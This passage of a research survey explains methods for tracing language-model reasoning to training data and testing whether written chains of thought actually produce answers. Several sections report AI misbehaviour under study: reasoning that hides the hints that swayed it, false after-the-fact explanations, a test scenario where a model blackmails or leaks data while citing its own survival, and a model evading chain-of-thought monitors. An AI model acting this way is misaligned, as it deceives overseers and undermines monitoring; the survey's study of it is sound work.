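For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in the 5 million documents, but outside the highly ranked ones. The highly ranked documents often explained the method instead. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

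Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them and weren't retrieving stored answers. They cautioned that their sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so it could have missed rare documents with a large effect. They also noted that it left out the later fine-tuning stage, in which developers train a model on example responses.

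### Testing influence scores by retraining

Two papers from 2026 tested whether influence scores identify the right training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) created cases in which they knew the source of a piece of knowledge. For example, they trained one small model on a collection of text and another on the same collection after removing every sentence they could find with a reflexive pronoun. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it had presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences, so those sentences should have high influence scores.

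The researchers scored about 5 million sentences with three versions of the influence function. They ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct example minus its influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the feature they had removed. The best results for their largest models were:

| What the model had learned | Example | Top-ten sentences with the feature |
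|---|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | "Which girls ran?" | At most 51% |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% |

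A simple keyword search did better than the best influence function only on reflexive pronouns, where all of its top ten sentences had the feature. Most of the other sentences that ranked highly for grammar were related to the feature. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

Facts were harder to trace. In the Wikipedia test with K-FAC, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. Some of the top sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Removing the sentences that mentioned both names lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

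These results weaken one part of the 2024 argument. If influence scores often miss the sentences from which a model learned a fact, the model may still have used an answer that doesn't appear in the top 500 documents. The other part, that questions requiring the same procedure share influential documents, doesn't depend on finding the answers. The 2026 models were also far smaller than Cohere's, and influence functions may behave differently on larger models.

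*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the pencil problem by studying how models learn arithmetic. Models with 86 million and 152 million parameters were trained on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples in a fixed format, single sums such as "88 * 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and computer code. Some problems required multiplying a number and then adding to it, but none required adding first and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems in that missing order, and the larger model learned to solve all of them.

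The MAGIC method works backwards through every training update instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum. To test its scores, the researchers removed sets of text blocks, retrained the model and compared the predicted changes in loss with the real ones. Agreement of 1 means that the method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than chance.

Over the full training of the smaller model, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, and 44.7% of the blocks received no usable score. Fixing this gave every block a score, but agreement was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, too low to distinguish from chance. But the method worked well over windows of 100 training steps. On the larger model, agreement was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three.

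Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the researchers retrained on the same blocks with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of blocks barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). The forms of arithmetic that mattered changed much less between runs. Worked examples and single sums were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and they were equally common among the most harmful 5%.

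To measure the overall benefit of each form, Lee and colleagues removed it from a later part of training, just as the model was starting to solve the test problems:

| Removed from training | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The worked examples had the same format as the test, so removing them may have deprived the model of practice with the format as well as with arithmetic.

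For a step like multiplying boxes by pencils, a claim about a type of document is therefore much easier to defend than a claim about a single document. Researchers can remove all worked examples from the training data and observe what happens. But if they name one worksheet as the origin of the step, the claim may not hold in an otherwise identical training run, and the best available scores become unreliable over a few hundred steps.

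### Tracing a part of the model

Influence functions can also explain how an internal part of a model formed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces the test loss in the formula with a measure of how well one part does its job, and calculates gradients only for that part's parameters. The paper mainly studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability that "B" comes next.

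The training text with the most influence on these heads was highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues tested this by retraining four small models. The heads formed later when the most influential samples were removed, up to a tenth of the text in the part of training when the heads form. Duplicating such samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Artificial text that imitated the repetitive patterns also strengthened the heads, by 10% to 16% at the end of the training period studied.

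None of these samples was essential, though. Models trained with and without them ended up with heads of similar strength, and the heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. An induction head is thus a clear case of a procedure that a model learns from many examples, though particular documents affect how fast it learns.

Applying this method to a step in a chain of thought requires knowing which parts of the model produced the step. The method also leaves out indirect effects, such as those of training text that changes an earlier component the induction head relies on.

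### Teaching a model to name its data

A developer can also prepare for tracing while training the model. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset its own tag and trains the model on every example twice, once in the normal way and once with a special token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later puts the special token before a question, the model gives an answer followed by a dataset tag.

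Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, including medical questions and biographies of invented authors. On new questions of the same kinds, the models gave the correct tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time. In another test, each question combined facts from two sources, and both correct tags appeared at least once in ten attempts more than 99% of the time. That test didn't penalise the model for also giving wrong tags.

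A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters did slightly better on the five datasets, at 98.0% and 98.6%. The classifier did not write the answers, so its success must come from differences between the datasets. DebugLM could also be recognising which dataset a question and answer resemble, without any access to what caused the answer. Mo and colleagues argue against this with a test in which the answer was a single letter. Text-matching methods failed, scoring almost 0% on one dataset, while DebugLM remained accurate. But DebugLM still had the question, which may be enough to recognise the dataset.

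The tags also covered only the data that the researchers added. Both models had learned arithmetic in their original training, which had no tag, so no correct tag would exist for a step like "multiply the boxes by the pencils". Adding the method to a finished model requires further training. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

### Tracing sentences to a teacher model

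Some training data comes from other language models. In reasoning distillation, a strong "teacher" model writes solutions to many problems, and developers train a weaker "student" model to imitate them. When the resulting distilled model solves a new problem, some of its sentences may reflect what it learned from the teacher, while others may reflect what it could already do before distillation.

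Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, classify these sentences by comparing three models. The distilled model first solves a problem. The researchers then give its solution to the teacher, the original student and the distilled model, and record the probability that each assigns to every token, given the text before it. They take the geometric mean of a sentence's token probabilities as its probability, because the product alone would shrink as sentences got longer. For a sentence of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216, which is 0.6.

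Call the three sentence probabilities T for the teacher, S for the original student and D for the distilled model. The method applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. If T, S and D are all within α of each other, the sentence is *shared*.
2. If T − S is greater than β, it is a *teacher* sentence.
3. If S − T is greater than β, it is a *student* sentence.
4. If T and S differ by less than β, it is *boosted*, meaning that both models could already produce it but distillation changed its probability.

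Liu and colleagues set α to 0.1 after asking ten people which differences looked negligible. They chose β separately for each model and set of questions, between 0.1 and 0.2, so that the categories overlapped as little as possible. Two invented sentences show how the rules work:

| Sentence | T | S | D | T − S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me check that every box holds 12 pencils." | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.5 | Teacher |
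| "So there are 36 pencils in total." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | Boosted |

Neither sentence is shared, because D differs from S by more than 0.1 in both rows. The first sentence is much more probable under the teacher model than under the student, so the second rule applies. The second sentence has the same probability under both models, so the last rule applies.

#### Results on mathematics and science questions

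The researchers applied the method to three distilled models, using questions from AIME24 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA-D (a set of difficult science questions). On average, more than 70% of the sentences at any given position were teacher or boosted. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models analyse the question and make a plan.

One model, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, switched almost entirely to sentences traced to its teacher after about 4,000 tokens. Before distillation, the student model could handle only about that much text, so it had no learned patterns of its own for longer solutions.

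In the two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, correct solutions contained more teacher sentences than wrong ones on both sets of questions, while wrong solutions contained more boosted sentences. In the larger LIMO-v2, correct solutions contained clearly more teacher sentences only early on, and more boosted sentences later.

This correlation alone doesn't show that teacher sentences improve solutions, so Liu and colleagues also used their categories to choose training data. When a teacher had written several solutions to a problem, they trained the student on the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four pairs of models, this raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points compared with choosing a solution at random.

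#### Why similar probabilities are not proof

The teacher label mainly reflects the gap between T and S, and D matters only in the first rule. Suppose T is 0.8 and both S and D are 0.3. The method labels this a teacher sentence, even though distillation has not made it any more likely. Conversely, the sentence about 36 pencils is labeled boosted, even though the teacher's text probably contributed to it, since its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.8 when the student trained on the teacher's solutions.

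T can also be high when neither model learned from the other. A stronger model often gives a sensible next step a higher probability than a weaker model does. Two models may also share a habit because they trained on the same web pages.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with a false teacher by analysing a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as if gpt-oss-120b had been its teacher. Teacher sentences then became the least common category, and student sentences were relatively common. This is good evidence that the method can favour the true teacher over another candidate. The method can't rule out a model that nobody tested, and a close relative of the true teacher would be harder to rule out than gpt-oss-120b.

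### What an outsider can establish

How much an outsider can trace depends on what the developer has released. Ai2 publishes the training data, intermediate versions and finished weights of its Olmo models, and says people can trace Olmo 3-Think's reasoning back to data and training decisions. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), university researchers have used influence functions on these models to study where their social reasoning comes from.

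Influence functions and text matching need the training data, so they are impossible when only the weights are public. Distillation tracing can still work if the teacher and the original student are also available, because it needs only token probabilities.

With a closed commercial model, an outsider usually has none of this. A search of the public web may find the same argument in an earlier document, which shows that the developer could have trained on the document, but not that the developer did. Sometimes this is enough, because an author has to cite earlier work whether or not it was in a model's training data. The mathematicians who objected to OpenAI's results in August 2026 could point to a proof published in 2016.

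An outsider can also change the numbers or names in a well-known problem. If the model still gives the original answer, it has probably memorised the problem. If it adapts correctly, it can apply a procedure, but the test doesn't identify the documents it learned the procedure from.

Anything more requires the developer's cooperation, ideally from the start of training. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) shows that recording the gradients needed for influence scores can take little extra time. It added 2.6% to the time for fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The scores are still the weak point. In one test on a smaller model, Nautival couldn't distinguish any of the influence methods from noise. In another test, the methods were no better than simpler techniques at finding deliberately corrupted training examples.

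## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A checker can confirm that every written step is valid and trace each one to its origin, even if those steps played no part in producing the answer. Philosophers have long studied the same problem in people, distinguishing between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason.

### Having a reason and relying on it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes an example that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A lawyer defends a man whom everyone believes guilty of eight murders. The lawyer is superstitious, and he believes his client didn't commit the eighth because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument in the evidence that establishes this, and he recognises that it does. But he wants so badly to believe that one person committed all eight murders that the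 argument alone couldn't have persuaded him, so his belief came from the cards rather than the argument. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, but Alvin Goldman disagreed.

The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Philosophers usually analyse it as a kind of causation, and causal faithfulness applies the same idea to a chain of thought. A model that settles on 26 and then writes perfect working for the pencil problem is like the lawyer, because its reasoning is sound but did not produce its answer.

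In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) gives a model's steps, without the intermediate numbers, to a separate system that isn't given the question. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, this system recovered 98% of the model's correct answers. The steps evidently contained a complete method for reaching the answers, but the model may have used another one.

It isn't quite enough for a step to cause the answer, either. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, someone is so rattled by seeing Sylvia that he spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but isn't his reason for it. Similarly, a written step could affect the answer through something other than its meaning, such as the length it adds to the chain.

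*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore requires both that the answer depend on the steps and that the chain disclose every critical factor behind the answer. Researchers mostly test dependence by interfering with the chain, and disclosure by interfering with the question:

| What researchers do | What they look for |
|---|---|
| Insert a hint into the question | An answer that follows the hint, after a chain that doesn't mention it |
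| Alter a step and let the model continue | Whether the error reaches the answer |
| Cut the chain short and demand an answer | The point after which the answer stops changing |
| Have the model write a step again many times | How far the distribution of final answers shifts |
| Delete a step and keep the rest | How much less probable the later text becomes |

### Hints that the chain leaves out

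In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that features of the prompt biased models' answers, and that the models justified those answers without mentioning the bias (recounted in Jia and Mu, 2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*). In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason, adding a hint about the answer to each question. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. According to Young (2026), who extended the test to 12 open models, earlier tests had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged what had influenced it in as few as 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

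Chains can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Something other than the facts in the two chains is probably pushing the model toward "yes".

But a chain that omits the hint can still affect the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of that chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times, then repeated this with longer and longer beginnings.

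The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences were copied, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint. The written steps carried the hint's influence to the answer, although a reader couldn't have found the hint in them.

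*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged whether people had behaved badly in 100 everyday situations. When it had no hint, 58% of its reasoning chains contained at least one step that durably changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points, compared with only 15% when it had a hint.

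Macar and colleagues removed the hint before the model continued the chain, so only the copied steps could carry its influence. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it could determine the answer whatever the steps were. In their experiment, the hint and the steps it inspired may each have been enough to produce the answer. The encyclopedia illustrates such overdetermination with a table that can stand on its four corner legs alone or on a fifth leg in the centre alone.

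### Altering the chain

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted thoughts into the reasoning of three open models. They used 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The inserted thought was an instruction to leave that item out, with either an absurd reason (Einstein is human, and the model hates humans) or a mild one (propagandists have misused his name). Each model answered each request 100 times with no inserted thought, 100 times with the absurd reason and 100 times with the mild one, for a total of 45,000 answers.

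The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out:

| Model | Item included, nothing inserted | Item included, absurd reason | Item included, mild reason | Influence admitted, absurd reason | Influence admitted, mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

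Text in the reasoning chain can clearly change the answer, though few ordinary steps are direct instructions. The models later explained their answers, usually with a respectable reason such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields, but these explanations were poor evidence of what had influenced them.

The last two columns seem to include cases in which the model named Einstein and so had no omission to explain. Excluding those cases could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to at most 63% for mild reasons and 7% for absurd ones.

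Jia and Mu tested more ordinary errors. In the pencil chain, their method would change the first line to "3 × 12 = 38", delete everything after it and let the model continue. A model that relies on the line should end up with 28. They did this to chains with which Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had reached the right answer, and collected 21,238 continuations:

| Questions | Gemma's usual accuracy | Altered chains that led to a wrong answer |
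|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH (harder reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors in the GSM8K chains were wrong numbers and operations, while those in the other chains were false statements, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations of task and error type. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of the GSM8K chains, while wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of the chains for BBH's arithmetic problems. The difficulty of the task therefore mattered far more than the kind of error. A third model, trained to reason, generally carried fewer errors into its answers.

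On GSM8K, Yang's separate system could nearly always recover the answer from the steps. The results come from different models, but together they suggest that a chain can contain everything needed for the answer even when the answer hardly depends on any one line. Gemma may still use correct lines. It might copy 36 from a correct line, but if the line is changed to "3 × 12 = 38", it can redo the multiplication from the question.

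Jia and Mu deliberately call a chain that passes their test "load-bearing" rather than faithful. They also see a problem with monitoring chains to catch bad behaviour. On easy tasks the chain may carry little information about the answer, and on hard tasks an error can spread before a monitor reacts.

### Cutting the chain short

Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 whether models needed their written reasoning by interrupting it, and found signs that larger models relied on it less. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted a model after every sentence and had it answer immediately. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning. The last switch in the answer is at the largest i for which Aᵢ and Aᵢ₊₁ differ.

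Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Simple rules for stopping early saved 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

These figures are good evidence that much of the text is unnecessary for getting the answer, but the paper's title claims more than they show. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option. If option C is the most probable throughout, but its probability rises from 0.3 before the reasoning to 0.95 after it, the method records no change, even though the reasoning made the model much more confident. The average also includes questions about which software tool to use, on which the model almost never changed its answer.

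Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, explain why interruption can also miss important sentences. In one of their problems, a model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first notes that each of the five digits takes up to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. If the model then writes "Let me convert the number to decimal and check" and we interrupt it there, it will still answer 20. The sentence therefore appears to have no effect, although without the interruption it would lead the model to 19.

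### Writing a sentence again

Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by letting the model finish. To measure the importance of a sentence Sᵢ, they keep everything before it and generate two sets of 100 continuations. In one set Sᵢ stays in place. In the other the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ, and the researchers keep only the continuations in which Tᵢ differs enough in meaning from Sᵢ. They then compare the final answers:

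importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers with the original sentence, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) is the distribution with a different one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Karim and colleagues used for cited passages.

Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of continuations with the sentence and 20 in the other 10%. With a different sentence, the split is 50/50. Then

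importance = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

The score is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A sentence that doesn't affect the answers scores 0. Swapping the two distributions would change the score to 0.37.

The researchers applied this to 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one right and one wrong for each of ten competition problems. They chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so that the answers could vary. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and turned back, mattered most, and those that recalled facts or carried out calculations mattered less. Interrupting the same chains had instead made the calculations look most important. Bogdan and colleagues argue that a calculation does produce the answer, but that earlier sentences have often already determined that the model will do it.

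Resampling takes a lot of compute. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of one such chain would take about 30 million tokens, assuming the average continuation is half as long as the chain.

#### Two meanings of "important"

Du and colleagues criticise the divergence because it doesn't show direction. A sentence that moved the split from 50/50 to 10/90 would also score 0.51, though it leads the model away from 19. Probability that moves among irrelevant wrong answers raises the score too. They use the advantage of a step instead, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

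advantage = (probability of the final answer after the step) − (probability before the step)

Both probabilities come from letting the model continue many times. The probability before the step includes continuations in which the model writes much the same step again, which can greatly change the advantage. In the example above, if the model writes the sentence half of the time, the probability of 19 beforehand is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the advantage is 0.2. If the model writes the sentence 99% of the time, the probability beforehand is 0.896 and the advantage is only 0.004. The importance formula still gives 0.51 in both cases, but its estimate would be mostly noise in the second because only about one continuation in 100 contains a different sentence.

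A step that the argument needs can therefore have no measurable advantage, because the model was always going to write it. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know which steps changed where the model was heading, and few did. In chains that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without its special reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps met their standard for a consequential step, a change of more than ten percentage points.

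They also found that larger models and reasoning modes mostly help by making the right answer likely from the first step, and conclude that the model has effectively solved such problems before it starts writing. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimates are based on answers the model gives after writing out the rest of its reasoning. A model that always does a sum correctly when it writes out the steps would score highly from the start, even if it could never do the sum without them.

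### AttriCoT

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that needs much less computation. It measures how each part of a single existing chain affects the probability of every later part. The method divides the question into units x₁ to x_S, and the chain and its answer into units y₁ to y_T. A unit can be a sentence or any other segment.

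For each unit yₜ of the output, the method fits a linear structural equation, which expresses an effect as a sum of contributions from its possible causes:

log-probability of yₜ = Σₛ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σ_τ βτₜ I(yτ) + γₜ + uₜ

The first sum covers all units of the question, and the second covers only the output units before yₜ. I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 otherwise. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, γₜ is a constant, and uₜ stands for influences outside the model. In practice the researchers average the log-probability over the tokens in yₜ so long units don't dominate.

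To estimate the scores, the method deletes one unit at a time and keeps everything else. After each deletion, the model computes the probability of every token in one pass over the remaining text, without generating anything new. A linear regression then finds the coefficients, with an optional penalty that pushes small ones toward zero. With single deletions and no penalty, each score is the drop in log-probability that the deletion caused.

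The pencil problem has two units in the question and four lines in the chain, so AttriCoT needs six deletions. Here are invented results for the third line, "36 − 10 = 26":

| Deleted unit | Log-probability of "36 − 10 = 26" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | |
| "3 boxes of 12 pencils" | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| "gives away 10 pencils" | −1.30 | 1.20 |
| "3 × 12 = 36" | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| "36 is even" | −0.15 | 0.05 |

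A score of 1.20 means that the deletion makes each token of the line about 3.3 times less probable on average. The subtraction depends on the result of the multiplication, but the multiplication scores only 0.15 because the model can still read the number 36 in "36 is even", a line the argument doesn't need. Deleting both lines might lower the log-probability by 1.00, whereas the linear equation predicts a drop of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that relying on linear equations and single deletions limits the method.

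One reading gives the effect of deleting a unit on all later units, so the method needs S + T readings. That number grows in proportion to the number of units, even though the number of pairs grows with its square. A question of 6 units and a chain of 144 would need 150 readings, while resampling would need 14,400 continuations.

#### Comparison with Thought Anchors

Bogdan and colleagues also have a cheaper method, which hides one sentence from the model and measures how the probabilities of later tokens change. Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with this method, not with resampling. They used each method to rank the earlier units by importance for a later one, deleted up to 20% of them from the top of the ranking, and measured how far the log-probability of the later unit fell. A better ranking should produce a larger total fall. This table gives AttriCoT's lead over the stronger version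 of the Thought Anchors method:

| Questions | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1% | 4% | 0.3% | −0.2% |

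The test favours AttriCoT because it deletes units and measures log-probabilities, as AttriCoT does to calculate its scores. The results are therefore better evidence that AttriCoT predicts the effects of deletion than that it finds causes in a wider sense. Asking language models to read the text and rank the units worked much worse. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 41% to 131% higher than the best of these models.

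### Causes and the stated argument

Lee and colleagues, who designed ReasoningFlow, tested whether the causes of a step match the premises that a reader would give it. They applied the sentence-hiding method from Thought Anchors to QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems, and used the resulting scores to predict which steps ReasoningFlow connects with an arrow. The scores predicted the arrows better than chance, but only about as well as assuming that each step depends on the steps just before it.

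Measurement errors may explain part of the mismatch. A language model drew most of ReasoningFlow's arrows and got some wrong. The hiding method is also imprecise, and its results correlated only weakly with those of resampling (0.20 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But even perfect measurements might not match the argument, because a line like "36 is even" can help the model without supporting anything. A premise can also be essential to the argument but have no measurable effect if the model would have recovered it elsewhere.

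Du and colleagues tested how well the text of a solution indicates which steps affected the answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that look equally important. The first, about the set-up of the problem, did not change the probability of the model's final answer, while the second, about the coordinates of point A, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

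The researchers asked language models to pick out the consequential steps in many such chains. The best model not trained for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the solution was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right.

A proof built from the text alone can show that the argument holds, but not that the model followed it. Evidence of what caused the answer has to come from running the model that wrote the reasoning or from examining its internal computation.

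### Objections to the tests

When researchers insert a sentence into a chain, it may be one the model would never have written there. Macar and colleagues studied how much this matters in invented scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or leak private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternative plans. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains barely changed how often the models carried out the blackmail or leak. The effects were much larger when the researchers let the model write at the insertion point and selected a sentence with the intended meaning. In some cases, the behaviour stopped entirely.

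A model that ignores an edited step might still rely on its own steps, which makes Jia and Mu's low figures for easy problems harder to interpret. They reply that models increasingly receive wrong steps from other sources, such as tools or other AI agents. This is a good reason to run the test, but resampling is a better way to find out whether the model's own steps produced the answer.

If a researcher removes a sentence, the model may write the same idea a few lines later, and the sentence will look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer appears in the rest of the chain. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they calculate its importance only from chains where it never reappears.

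In the blackmail scenario, a simpler measure had given all kinds of sentence about the same importance, but the new one showed that plans had clearly more effect than the rest. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. The model had stated self-preservation as a reason, but these sentences had almost no effect on its decision (0.001 to 0.003 nats). The method can't remove the question from the prompt or what the model learned in training.

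A step that strongly affects the answer may still not be an accurate account of how the model reached it. In the experiment with the professor's hint, the steps influenced the answer but didn't mention the hint that had influenced them. Some researchers argue that a chain is better understood as a place where the model stores intermediate results than as a message to a reader. On that view, the number 36 could strongly affect the answer even if the words around it were misleading. Resampling can detect a step's effect but can't show whether the step's meaning caused it. Inserting hints can expose omissions, but only of influences that somebody thought to test.

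Macar and colleagues reply that an incomplete chain can still be informative. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates with identical CVs but different names. Chains in such tests almost never give ethnicity or gender as a reason, but by resampling thousands of them, the researchers could identify the considerations that swayed decisions, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified, and compare how often they appeared for different names. This evidence comes from many chains together, so it reveals a bias in the model but doesn't prove what produced any one decision.

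Nearly all of these experiments used open models, because the tests need the raw chain and often the ability to edit it. Hao and colleagues left out closed models for this reason. For the strongest commercial models, outsiders have to rely largely on what developers publish. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how useful its chain of thought is for monitoring. OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. Monitoring only requires the chain to contain enough information to detect a certain behaviour, so these results don't measure whether Astra's written steps produce its answers.

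## Checking a step from the model's internal computation

Editing a chain and rerunning the model can show that a step affected the answer, but not how the model used it. Someone who has the model's parameters can inspect every number the model calculates while it writes "3 × 12 = 36", but there are millions of these numbers, and they aren't labeled with what they represent.

### Features and transcoders

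The small model Llama 3.1 8B passes each token through 32 layers. At each layer it represents the token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called an activation. Within the layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the result. Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, so researchers look for features, patterns of activity that tend to appear when the text involves something recognisable, such as multiplication.

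A transcoder is an extra network that imitates one MLP but expresses what it does in features. For an input x,

MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers that one feature adds to the activation, and each f is the strength of that feature on this input. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues gave every layer of Llama a transcoder with 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active for a given token. Most f values are therefore zero, so a person only has to interpret the few that aren't.

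### An attribution graph for one step

An attribution graph maps how the active features influenced each other and the output on one particular text. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidates for the next token. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, write the weight of the arrow from a feature s to a target t as

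A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the strength of the feature and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of it on the target. Suppose a feature for "equal groups" has a strength of 3 and an effect of 0.5 on a multiplication feature. It contributes 1.5. If a feature for "giving away" has a strength of 1 and an effect of −0.4, it contributes −0.4 and weakens the multiplication feature slightly. (These features and numbers are invented.)

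The program starts from the most probable next tokens and works backwards, keeping the strongest contributions. Arrows in the resulting graph represent numerical influence, unlike those in a dependency graph, which show that one step supports another.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao and colleagues used these graphs to predict whether a step is wrong. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

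1. **Replace the MLPs.** Transcoders take the place of all the MLPs, so the calculation has to pass through features.
2. **Build the graph.** For each step, the program builds an attribution graph at the step's last token and keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.
3. **Measure it.** The program reduces the graph to a fixed list of measurements. Some are overall figures, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Others describe how strong the features are and which layers they occur in, or how densely the arrows connect them.
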